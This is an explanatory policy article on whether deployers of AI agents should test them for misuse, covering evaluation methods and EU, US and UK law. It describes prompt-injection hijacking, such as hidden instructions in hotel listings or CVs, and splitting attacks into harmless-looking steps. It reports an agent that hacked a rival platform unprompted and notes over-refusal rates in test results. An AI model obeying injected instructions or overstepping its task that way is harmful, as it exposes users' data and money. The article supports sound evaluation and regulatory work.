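# Should deployers of AI agents have to test them for misuse, and what may developers do for them?

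## Who builds an agent, who deploys it and what a misuse evaluation tests

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. It runs on an AI model, usually a large language model. Many of the companies that sell or run agents buy access to a model that another company trained, then add software for tasks such as booking trips, answering customers or fixing code. If someone uses such an agent to commit fraud, at least two companies could have checked for that danger beforehand: the one that trained the model and the one that deployed the agent. Whether the law should require the second company to check is a new question.

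The idea of testing AI models for their usefulness to wrongdoers was first applied to the companies that train them. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed that developers test their most advanced models for "dangerous capabilities", such as exploiting software flaws or helping to build a weapon. They were concerned with harms on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They thought nothing could replace developers' own tests, because a developer's researchers know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders.

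Later that year, in the OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues distinguished the firm that trains a model from the firm that builds an agent on it and from the person who uses the agent. They suggested that it might be important to require deployers "(or model developers operating on their behalf)" to find out how much harm their agents could enable, to help decide what other precautions to take. This tentative suggestion was one sentence long, and they left open which capabilities anyone should have to test for.

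### Developer, deployer and user

The developer is the organisation that trains the underlying model. The deployer configures an agent on that model and uses it or offers it to others; the resulting product is an agentic service. The user, a person or a firm, gives the agent its tasks. The scaffold is what the deployer adds to the model, namely the prompts, memory, tools and permissions that let a text-producing model act.

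A hypothetical travel firm buys access to a model and builds an agent that plans and books trips. When a customer describes a journey in a chat window, the agent browses airline and hotel sites, writes to hotels from the firm's email address, reads the replies and pays with the customer's stored card. The firm wrote the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the customer types anything), chose the tools and required the agent to ask the customer before any payment above a set sum. The firm is the deployer and its customers are the users.

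In practice, the roles of developer and deployer often overlap. Shavit and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant for which OpenAI trained the model and hosted it with some of the assistant's tools, while another company wrote the prompt and the interface. They count both companies as deployers. If the second company had trained the model further on its own data, it would have taken on part of the developer's role too.

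"Deployer" has two established meanings. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the firm that stands between developer and user and adapts the model to a purpose. In the EU AI Act, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Reed and colleagues call this actor the user and find the Act's wording unhelpful. Yesiltuna (2026) compares competing drafts of the Act and shows that they used "user" and "deployer" for much the same actor. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms slightly differently, counting the people who build a scaffold as developers and keeping "deployer" for whoever runs the agent and serves it to users.

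| Source | Trains the model | Builds an agent on it and offers it | Uses the agent at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit and colleagues | model developer | system deployer | user |
| Chan and colleagues | developer | developer (builds the scaffold) and deployer (runs the agent) | user |
| Reed and colleagues | developer | deployer | user |
| EU AI Act | provider of the model | provider of the system | deployer |

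A rule that "deployers must test" therefore applies to different companies depending on how its writer defines "deployer". Reed and colleagues would call the travel firm a deployer. Under the Act, the firm would be a provider to its customers, and also a deployer if its own staff used the agent.

### Three arrangements

Sometimes the same company builds and deploys an agent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the model behind ChatGPT agent, gave it a remote browser, a terminal for running code and connections to accounts such as Google Drive, and offers the agent under its own name. In such cases, duties on the deployer and the developer fall on the same company.

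The travel firm is an example of a second arrangement, in which the deployer builds its own agent on a model bought from another company. *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists what a working agent needs besides a prompt: somewhere to run the code it writes, credentials to reach data, sessions that staff can observe, and infrastructure that grows with use. In setting these up, the deployer decides what the agent can reach and who can watch it, even though it did not train the model.

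In the third arrangement, called a managed agent, the developer hosts and runs the agent for the deployer. With Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*, launched in April 2026, the customer defines the agent's tasks, tools and guardrails, and Anthropic runs the agent on its own infrastructure. Anthropic's software controls when the agent calls a tool, what information stays in the model's context and how the agent recovers from errors. Early customers included Notion, Rakuten and Asana.

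Some agents are already run partly by the developer and partly by the customer. In one arrangement, which customers describe in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic runs the agent's loop, the cycle in which the model picks an action and receives the result. The customer controls the sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where the actions take place. A tester would need both companies to cooperate in order to test the whole system.

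### Misuse by users, hijacking and accidents

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose. Two kinds of people can misuse an agent, and one is its user. For example, a customer of the travel firm might enter stolen card numbers, have the agent buy refundable tickets and collect the refunds.

In hijacking, an outside attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, and the model treats them as orders. This technique is known as prompt injection. For example, a fake hotel listing could contain a hidden line that tells the agent to forward the guest's passport details. George Chalhoub of the UCL Interaction Centre told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions" and could let an attacker extract emails, steal personal data or reach passwords. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*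 (2026) reported that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, attacks made directly through the chat seldom worked, while those made through tools and outside content succeeded more often. A chatbot that has no tools and reads no outside content is not exposed to this second kind of attack.

Agents also do harm that nobody intended. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and finds that it has bought an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Some accidents look much more like crimes: Reed and colleagues cite a newspaper report of July 2026 about an OpenAI agent that hacked a rival platform by itself. If no person wanted the break-in, it was not misuse in the sense used here, and a test that starts from a human attacker could easily miss it. (The Act's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is wider. It covers predictable uses outside a system's intended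 purpose and requires no ill will.)

The distinction matters because a safeguard against one kind of harm may be useless against another. OpenAI sorted the risks of Operator, a browser agent it released in January 2025, by whether the user, the model or the website was at fault. One safeguard required the agent to ask the user for confirmation before it completed a purchase or sent an email. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the agent asked in 92% of the test cases that called for it, and confirmations cut the risk from model mistakes by about 90%. The same question would help an honest customer of the travel firm, who might notice a hijacked payment, but it wouldn't stop the customer with the stolen cards, who would approve the purchase.

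### The steps of an evaluation

A misuse-capability evaluation measures how much an agent could help someone who wants to cause a stated harm. A safeguard evaluation measures how well refusals, filters, permissions and monitoring stop that help. Two official documents explain how to do both: NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft voluntary guidance from the US standards agency, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most capable models. Both address developers first. NIST also gives deployers a role, but advises them to start from the developer's information and focus mainly on safeguards and monitoring.

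A misuse evaluation begins with a harm and an attacker. NIST calls the combination a threat profile, which covers who the attacker is, what chain of tasks leads to the harm, where in that chain the model would help and what damage would follow. The travel firm might describe a fraudster with a hundred stolen card numbers and no programming skill, who has to find refundable fares, book them under many names and divert the refunds. The firm would need a separate profile for a gang that wants passport data.

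Next, the evaluators choose whether to test the model without safeguards, the model with safeguards, or the complete agent with its tools. This choice can greatly raise or lower the result. For example, OpenAI trained Operator from GPT-4o to work through a screen and a cursor, and compared the two on small tasks that might help an AI system acquire resources. GPT-4o created a Bitcoin wallet in 86% of attempts, and Operator did so in 10%. OpenAI found that Operator often misread long strings of characters on the screen.

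The next step is elicitation, the effort to draw out the most that the system can do. When OpenAI reran the Operator tests with more detailed prompts that steered around the agent's weaknesses, success at loading a software package and launching a server rose from 0% to 90%. An evaluator who had stopped at the first attempt would have reported that the agent could not do it. The European Commission's chapter therefore commits developers to test with the skill of the relevant attackers and with the scaffold and tools that the developers expect the model to have in use. It gives 20 working days as a suitable period for most such evaluations. If attackers could still put in more effort than the evaluators did, NIST advises taking that gap into account when interpreting the results.

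A raw success rate means little until the evaluators compare it with what the attacker could do anyway. The quantity of interest is the difference:

uplift = (what the attacker achieves with the agent) − (what the same attacker achieves with other available tools)

The measured uplift depends on the unit. If the fraudster completes nine bookings in ten both by hand and with the agent, the uplift in success rate is zero. But if the agent makes 300 bookings an hour and the fraudster alone makes twelve, the uplift in speed is 25-fold. NIST lists scale, frequency and cost alongside effectiveness as things to compare. In hijacking, an outsider without the agent can reach the customer's card or correspondence only through ordinary phishing or a break-in, so most of the uplift consists of access that the deployer itself gave the agent.

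In the last step, a red team tries to defeat the safeguards and reach the harmful goal in realistic conditions. NIST recommends giving the team at least as much information as a real attacker would have, and making its task easier if it has less time or expertise. OpenAI followed roughly this order with Operator. Its staff first explored a version with no safeguards, the company then added some, and outside testers in twenty countries tried to get around them. In some cases the testers used mock websites, databases and emails to avoid doing real damage, and OpenAI acknowledged that the findings might understate the worst case.

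The finished Operator agent refused 97% of requests for help with illicit activities on OpenAI's own test set. It also refused many harmless requests, scoring 55% on a standard test that includes a check for needless refusals, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. An agent that refuses too many honest customers may be safe but won't stay in business, so a refusal rate needs to be reported with a measure of needless refusals.

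### What a test of the model alone can show

Suppose the developer has tested its model thoroughly, without the travel firm's scaffold, and shares the results. The firm would learn how convincingly the model writes an email in a hotel's name, whether it refuses an openly fraudulent request and how often it follows an instruction hidden in a standard test page. The firm's agent will start with these properties of the model, though its prompt or further training may change them.

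The firm could not learn from the results whether its payment tool accepts a card in somebody else's name, how many bookings one account can make before anyone notices, or whether customers' passport scans sit in the mailbox that the agent reads. Nor could it learn that a series of small payments can stay below the amount at which the agent has to ask for approval, or that people trust a scam email more readily when it comes from a real travel company's address. The answers depend on choices that the firm makes when it builds the agent. Chan and colleagues make the general point that testing before deployment does not account for what deployers and users later add, whether by further training, by connecting tools or by structuring the calls to the model so that it pursues goals better.

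A developer can narrow the gap by testing the model in a trial scaffold with a browser, a dummy mailbox and a test card. Shevlane and colleagues advised testing models both with and without such additions. The trial would show whether the model can complete the refund fraud, from the first search to the last booking. The developer would still have to guess the firm's spending limits, permissions and monitoring unless the firm supplied them.

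The developer's help could count towards a legal duty in two ways. Under delegation, the travel firm keeps the duty, but the developer or someone else tests the firm's actual agent on its behalf. Under reliance, the firm adopts a test the developer has already done. The white paper's phrase "on their behalf" fits delegation better. Reliance costs less, but how useful it is depends on how closely the configuration the developer tested resembles the one the firm's customers use.

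## What the law requires of deployers and developers

As of December 2026, deployers seldom have a legal duty to test for misuse, though delegation and reliance both presuppose one. Where the AI laws of the EU, California and New York deal with misuse, they mostly require the developers of the most capable models to do the evaluation. The duties that legislators have given deployers mostly concern discrimination, privacy and other rights. The EU will also require companies that build "high-risk" AI systems to test them, but not before December 2027.

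### The division of duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024, though many of its rules start later. It divides duties among the provider of a model, the provider of a system and the deployer, which in the Act means whoever uses the system at work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent built on another company's model therefore falls under two sets of rules, one for the model and one for the agent. In the travel firm's case, the developer answers for the model and the firm answers for the agent.

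| Provision | Who has the duty | Testing | Misuse | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | evaluation, including adversarial tests | yes, if the harm is large enough | August 2025 |
| Articles 9 and 15 | provider of a high-risk system | tests before sale | foreseeable misuse and outside attacks | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 26 | deployer of a high-risk system | none | only indirectly | December 2027 or August 2028 |
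| Article 27 | public bodies and some private deployers | none, but a written assessment | not named | December 2027 |
| Article 5, new ban on sexual imagery | provider and deployer of any AI system | none named, but providers need safeguards that work | yes | December 2026 |

### Model providers: Article 55 and the code of practice

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models that are as capable as the most advanced ones and could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, document adversarial tests, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines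 since August 2026.

The Commission's voluntary code of practice gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. As *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains, every signatory must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. The first three are mainly forms of misuse. Signatories must also look for other risks, but these count as systemic only if they are specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on the model. Outside evaluators take part in the tests. The developer then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

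A developer that follows the code would probably find out whether its model can run a phishing campaign against millions of people, since the code covers large-scale scams, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. But the developer would have no duty to find out whether one customer with a hundred stolen card numbers can cheat airlines through the travel firm's agent. That fraud is too small to be systemic, and it depends on the firm's payment tool.

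Even for large harms, Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that model-level tests would catch everything. An attacker can divide a plan into steps that each look harmless. Outside evaluations happen at set intervals, so they may miss a scheme that develops slowly. A developer can release a model in stages and choose who gets access, but neither measure controls what its customers then build.

As part of the remedy, the Act requires all providers of general-purpose models, including less capable ones, to give the companies that build on them a "good understanding" of what the model can and cannot do. Gardhouse and colleagues find this duty underspecified. A developer could report that its model performs well across many tasks and add a few general caveats, and the Act gives the recipient few procedures for demanding more. The travel firm might learn that the model "can be vulnerable to prompt injection"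 without learning how often attacks through email succeed.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act's testing duties for system providers apply only to high-risk systems. An agent can count as high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU safety legislation already regulates, such as a medical device. Or its provider may intend it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, migration, the administration of justice and access to essential services. A provider can avoid the high-risk classification in those areas by documenting why its system poses no significant risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept this exemption and simplified the registration it requires.

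Nannini and colleagues sorted common business agents by these rules. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, but one that handles invoices is high-risk only if it also judges people's creditworthiness. Customer-service agents that look up orders and pay refunds, and agents that write, test and deploy code, normally have to meet only the Act's transparency rules, alongside data protection law. Annex III doesn't list booking holidays either, so the travel firm could sell its agent without any of the tests in Articles 9 and 15.

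Because classification depends heavily on the purpose the provider intends, and misuse departs from that purpose, the high-risk list is a poor guide to which agents are useful to criminals. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a case, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a group most likely sponsored by the Chinese state used agents based on Claude for cyber-espionage. An agent that writes and runs code is much more useful for such work than one that ranks job applicants, but only the second is made high-risk by its ordinary purpose.

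General-purpose agents are harder to classify because people can use them for almost anything. Under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, such a system counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the provider's other materials show that those uses are feasible and foreseeable. If the final guidelines keep this rule, a company offering an assistant "for any office task" would have to exclude recruitment convincingly or accept all the duties that apply to high-risk systems. The rule would not add any testing for the travel firm, because its agent has one narrow purpose.

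### System providers: Articles 9 and 15

If a system does count as high-risk, Article 9 of the Act requires its provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must estimate the risks from both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It must also test the system before putting it on the market, against metrics and thresholds that it has set in advance. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

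Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. It mentions poisoned training data, and also inputs that cause a model to make mistakes, which describes prompt injection reasonably well.

Suppose the travel firm also built a recruitment agent and sold it to other employers. To comply with Article 15, it would need to know whether hidden text in a CV could hijack the agent and make it put that candidate first. Article 9 would be the better basis for asking whether a dishonest recruiter could misuse the agent to collect applicants' personal details for identity theft, because the recruiter is an authorised user, not a third party.

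It is less certain how far these requirements reach. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the attacks listed in Article 15 involve tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points. An attack that leads an agent through a long series of innocuous actions fits the list less well. They also think Article 9 leaves out some harms that emerge only in use, because the provider could not have addressed them through design.

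Technical standards should eventually specify testing methods for providers. In April 2026, when Nannini and colleagues wrote, the standards for risk management and cybersecurity were still confidential working drafts, and the European standards bodies hoped to finish them by the end of the year. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, had published no guidance specifically on agents. Some providers will be able to meet Article 15's security requirements another way, by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, if it covers their system.

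### Deployers: Articles 26 and 27

An employer that bought the recruitment agent would be a deployer under the Act. Article 26 would require the employer to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the agent according to the provider's instructions. The employer would also have to monitor how the agent works, keep its logs and assign people to oversee it. None of these duties includes evaluating the agent before first use.

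Article 27 does require an assessment beforehand, but a different one. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance must describe in writing how they will use the system, whom it could harm and what they will do if harm occurs. The subject is fundamental rights. A city could complete the form for a welfare agent without anyone attempting to trick the agent into paying a false claim. The 2026 amendments made the form easier to fill in: the text that the Council of the EU (2026) published lets deployers refer to their data protection assessments and instructs the AI Office to produce a template questionnaire. (Article 27 also allows some use of earlier assessments, including the provider's.)

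Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act addresses misuse "only indirectly" once a system reaches its deployer. Deployers must obey certain bans, such as those on manipulative AI, and meet some transparency duties. But they do not have to anticipate or guard against new malicious uses of an agent, even if an outsider might hijack it or a user might repurpose it.

The conclusion rests on a reading of the text, since the high-risk rules do not yet apply and no court has interpreted them. It is probably right, but it understates the gap for most agents, because Gardhouse and colleagues analysed agents that are high-risk and also run on a model with systemic risk, the most heavily regulated combination. They also use "deployer" in the Act's sense, whereas the travel firm is a provider to its customers. The firm falls outside the high-risk rules for a different reason: Annex III does not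 cover what it sells.

A deployer could still end up with a duty to test in two ways. First, the provider of a high-risk system might write into the instructions that each customer must test its own configuration before launch. Article 26 would then oblige the customer to do so, though the Act does not expressly require the provider to include such an instruction. Second, Article 32 of the GDPR requires anyone who controls or processes personal data to keep it secure, and lists regular testing of that security among the appropriate measures. The travel firm's agent reads passport scans, so the firm should test whether a malicious hotel listing can extract them. Article 32 would not require the firm to test for refund fraud, which need not involve a leak of personal data.

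### The new dates

The duties of system providers and deployers were to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. Parliament and the Council postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which they signed on 8 July and published on 24 July. The postponement covers Articles 9, 15, 26 and 27. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for Annex III systems, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls "stand-alone". For AI embedded in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

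The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the rules because the technical standards and the national bodies that are to check compliance were late, which had made the burden on companies heavier than expected. Once the rules start to apply, they will cover a system already on the market only if its design then changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Companies often change an agent's prompts, tools and underlying model, so whether the rules come to cover it will depend largely on which changes count as significant.

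Under the regulation, the AI Office will generally have sole authority over systems whose provider developed the model or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. National authorities will supervise most others. An inquiry into the travel firm's agent could therefore involve a national authority for the agent and the AI Office for the model.

### A ban that depends on foreseeable misuse

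Regulation 2026/1744 amended the AI Act to ban, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to every AI system, high-risk or not, including image generators inside agents.

A provider also breaks the law if its system, though not made for this purpose, can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material without significant technical modification, and the provider has not put adequate safeguards in place. The safeguards must take account of foreseeable misuse, which, according to the recitals (the explanatory part of the regulation), includes attempts to get around the safeguards. Under the recitals, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. The regulation does not specify a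 test, but it is hard to see how a provider could demonstrate this without trying to defeat its own filters.

A tester who succeeds in such a trial may have created illegal material. The recitals state that the ban should not prevent legitimate red-teaming where national law provides a defence for it.

A deployer breaks this rule only by using a system to make the material. According to the recitals, a deployer that uses a poorly protected system for lawful ends commits no offence, even if the provider should have protected it better. Legislators were considering deliberate misuse of AI here, and they gave only the provider a duty to prevent it. Under the Act's definitions, however, the provider may well be a small company that built its product on someone else's model.

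### Colorado's duty on deployers and its repeal

Colorado's SB 24-205, enacted in May 2024, was the most ambitious attempt in the United States to make deployers assess AI before using it. It applied to companies that use AI in "consequential" decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. These companies were to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management programme, and complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial modification. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, its data, its performance and known limitations, and any foreseeable risk of discrimination.

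The requirement did not cover misuse. A bank could have complied by showing that its lending agent treated applicants of different ethnic origin equally, even if anyone could have persuaded the agent to approve a loan in a false name. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act has the same emphasis. In both cases, legislators were thinking of deployers wronging the people they make decisions about, rather than criminals misusing deployers' tools.

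The act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 they repealed the deployers' assessment duty through SB 26-189. Opponents had objected to the burden from the start. Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act with reservations, warning that its complicated compliance rules could hold back the state's technology companies and that it departed from ordinary discrimination law by disregarding intent. President Trump singled out the act in his December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, arguing that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers. Supporters replied that people who are refused a job or a flat rarely know that software was involved, so they cannot complain effectively afterwards. They argued that someone therefore had to look for bias in advance, and that the company making the decision was in a position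 to do so.

No company ever had to comply with Colorado's law, so it provides no evidence of what the assessments would have cost or found. It does show that a general duty on deployers is hard to keep in place, even when it covers a narrower subject than misuse.

### Duties on frontier developers in other American laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies only to developers of "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess whether their models could cause a catastrophe and how they use outside evaluators. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessments. The law does not prescribe particular tests.

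For this purpose, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model that evades its developer's control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. The oversight condition is an odd fit for misuse, because an attack in which a human hacker closely directs an agent throughout may fall outside the definition, however much the agent contributed.

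SB 53 uses "deploy" to mean a developer making a model available to others. The travel firm is one of those others and has no duties under SB 53 unless it trains a frontier model itself.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, and like that law it applies to large frontier developers. They must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee them. Neither law requires a company that only builds agents on a model it has bought to do any testing.

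Some bills would go further. SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025, originally proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been voluntary and would have helped developers defend lawsuits over injury or damage. Because the bill covered applications, a company like the travel firm could have sought a certificate for its agent. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal evaluation programme before release. The programme would cover misuse, because it would look at the use of AI as a weapon as well as loss of control, but this bill too puts the duty on developers of advanced systems.

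### Proposals and guidance in other countries

The British government said in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Pressure for a broader law comes mainly from people concerned with rights. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), sent to the prime minister on 1 December, complained that the government had not answered a report by Parliament's human rights committee, although a reply was due by 14 November. The letter lists the committee's three principles as equality, privacy and an effective remedy. A law based on these principles might well put duties on deployers, but there is no reason to expect those duties to include misuse testing.

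Australia came closer to proposing such a duty. In a September 2024 consultation paper, the government suggested ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI that would bind both developers and deployers. One would require them to test models and systems before use and monitor them afterwards, though the paper framed the tests mainly in terms of performance. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead, and a proposal for a law on AI standards has since followed.

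The advice closest to the travel firm's situation is voluntary. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the country's media and technology regulator published in January 2026, is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they built or bought them. It advises them to limit each agent's tools and permissions and to test before launch whether the agent completes its tasks, follows the organisation's policies and calls its tools correctly. It also warns of attacks on an agent's tools and memory. NIST's draft guidance on misuse risk is voluntary too, though a court might consult either document when deciding what a careful company would have done.

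### Liability after harm

Even without a duty to test, a company may have to pay for harm that a test would have prevented. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. It treats software, including software used over the internet, as a product, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The developer of a model can also be liable, as the maker of a component, if the defect is in the model. A company that only uses an agent is normally not liable under the directive unless it has substantially modified the agent.

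A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use and any cybersecurity requirements that apply. A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by showing that a criminal exploited the defect. It can avoid liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but that defence would be weak if the defect was a vulnerability to a well-known form of prompt injection that a competent tester could have tried quickly.

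The directive would still do little for most victims of the travel firm's agent. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial loss or breaches of privacy by themselves. The airlines could not claim for fraudulent refunds, and a customer could not claim merely because a hijacked agent had sent her passport to a stranger. If the agent had wiped her private photo archive, she might have a case. If a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm that occurred, courts must presume it is defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. But the AI Act's high-risk requirements will not provide such rules for the travel firm's agent, even after 2027. In 2025 the Commission also withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue providers and deployers of AI for negligence.

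In the United Kingdom, regulators have so far relied on laws that predate agents. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. According to A&O Shearman's *DRCF paper on the future of agentic AI*, the forum's March 2026 foresight paper took the view that a company's responsibility for obeying the law stays the same however autonomously its agent acts. On 30 October, the four regulators issued a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing rules apply to personal AI agents and how the regulators will work together as more people use these agents. On 16 November, they wrote to ministers setting out what they expect of companies that bring such agents to market (DRCF, 2026).

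Existing rules contain a limited testing duty, though a joint statement cannot create a new one. The UK's version of the GDPR keeps Article 32, which refers to regular security tests. If a hijacked agent leaks customer data, the company that deployed it may have to show the data protection regulator what it tested and when.

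## Arguments for and against putting the duty on deployers

Few deployers have to test for misuse today, so anyone who wants to change that must explain why deployers should have the duty as well as developers. The usual argument is based on what developers and deployers each know about an agent and what each can change about it.

### Knowledge and control

Reed and colleagues take their principle from Fraser and Suzor, who argued in *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025) that holding a party accountable makes sense only when it both knows about a risk and can control it. Reed and colleagues find that no company meets both conditions for AI agents. The developer knows the model's limitations and how it tends to fail, but not how customers will use it. The deployer adapts the model for the setting where the harm occurs, but is often smaller and less skilled, and may never hear what the developer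 found.

The travel firm has a lot of control, since it chose the agent's tools and permissions and decides who can open an account. In 2026, American and allied cyber agencies issued guidance for organisations that adopt agents. According to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, good practice includes giving an agent only the access it needs, monitoring it closely, introducing it in phases and having a person approve high-risk actions. A developer can recommend these measures, but when the travel firm runs its own agent, it has to do most of the work of carrying them out.

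The argument from knowledge and control supports a duty to test better than it supports a duty to pay for whatever goes wrong, because the firm lacks knowledge and testing is a way to get it. Even if the firm could not have foreseen a particular refund fraud, it could probably have spent a week testing whether its agent would allow one.

Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility by each company's contribution to the risk and its capacity to prevent it. They object to rules that put everything on one party, including the deployer, because that party then answers for things it can neither know nor control. Some risks come from a combination of choices that are each reasonable. For example, a developer may train its model to follow instructions in documents because most customers want that, and the travel firm may connect the model to its mailbox because the agent has to read hotels' replies.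 To test the combination properly, the firm needs to know how the model treats instructions in emails. Developers often keep such information confidential, so a duty on deployers would work poorly unless developers also had a duty to share it.

### A layer for each company

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed a way to divide the work. They distinguish three layers of evaluation:

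- **Capability:** what the system can do and what it produces.
- **Human interaction:** what happens when people use it in a particular setting.
- **Systemic impact:** its effects on society, the economy and the environment.

One proposal gives developers the main responsibility for evaluating capability, because they know most about what they build. Companies that turn models into applications are best placed to evaluate how people interact with them, and should also test any technical parts they modify, such as filters. Governments and other outside bodies are often best placed to study systemic impact.

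The idea comes from safety engineering. Industries that handled hazardous materials in closed settings could examine each component for faults and add up the results. This works badly when people and software interact freely, because an accident can happen even when no part has failed.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) applies the same layers to AI systems that plan and act for a user. In its example, a cloud company supplies a basic model to a business, which adapts it and offers it to students. The supplier may have to test whether the model suits educational use, taking into account how people are likely to use it. The business then has "additional evaluation responsibilities" for its own version. Gabriel and colleagues say that evaluators must also consider unintended uses, such as people trying to get an assistant to help them commit a crime.

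In the travel firm's case, the developer would test how often the model obeys instructions hidden in web pages. The firm would test whether such instructions, placed in a hotel listing, can extract a passport scan from its mailbox. A public body could track whether booking agents are increasing refund fraud across the industry.

This proposed division is sensible, but neither work offers evidence that companies test better under it. The second is not independent support for the first, since several of the same researchers wrote both, most of them at Google DeepMind, which is itself a developer. Their main example is misinformation, where the likely victim is the user, whereas much misuse, such as fraud committed with the travel agent, harms other people. They also give every actor some responsibility for every layer, which may be right ethically, but a regulator has to know which company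 to fine.

### Small firms and repeated tests

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) discusses the practical objections most thoroughly. It defines a "downstream developer" as anyone who modifies another company's model, whether by training it further, building a scaffold or some other means. The travel firm would count, but a company that used a finished agent unchanged would not. There are many such firms. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year.

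Many deployers would struggle to test well. A firm that reaches a model only through the developer's interface cannot examine the model's internals, and may weaken its safeguards without noticing. Williams and colleagues cite research in which further training on harmless, widely used data weakened a model's safeguards. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warns that some small businesses selling AI services will lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. Small firms working on agents have already told the DRCF that privacy rules take a lot of time to navigate. Some firms might respond to another costly rule by leaving the market, and others might ignore it and hope that nobody checks.

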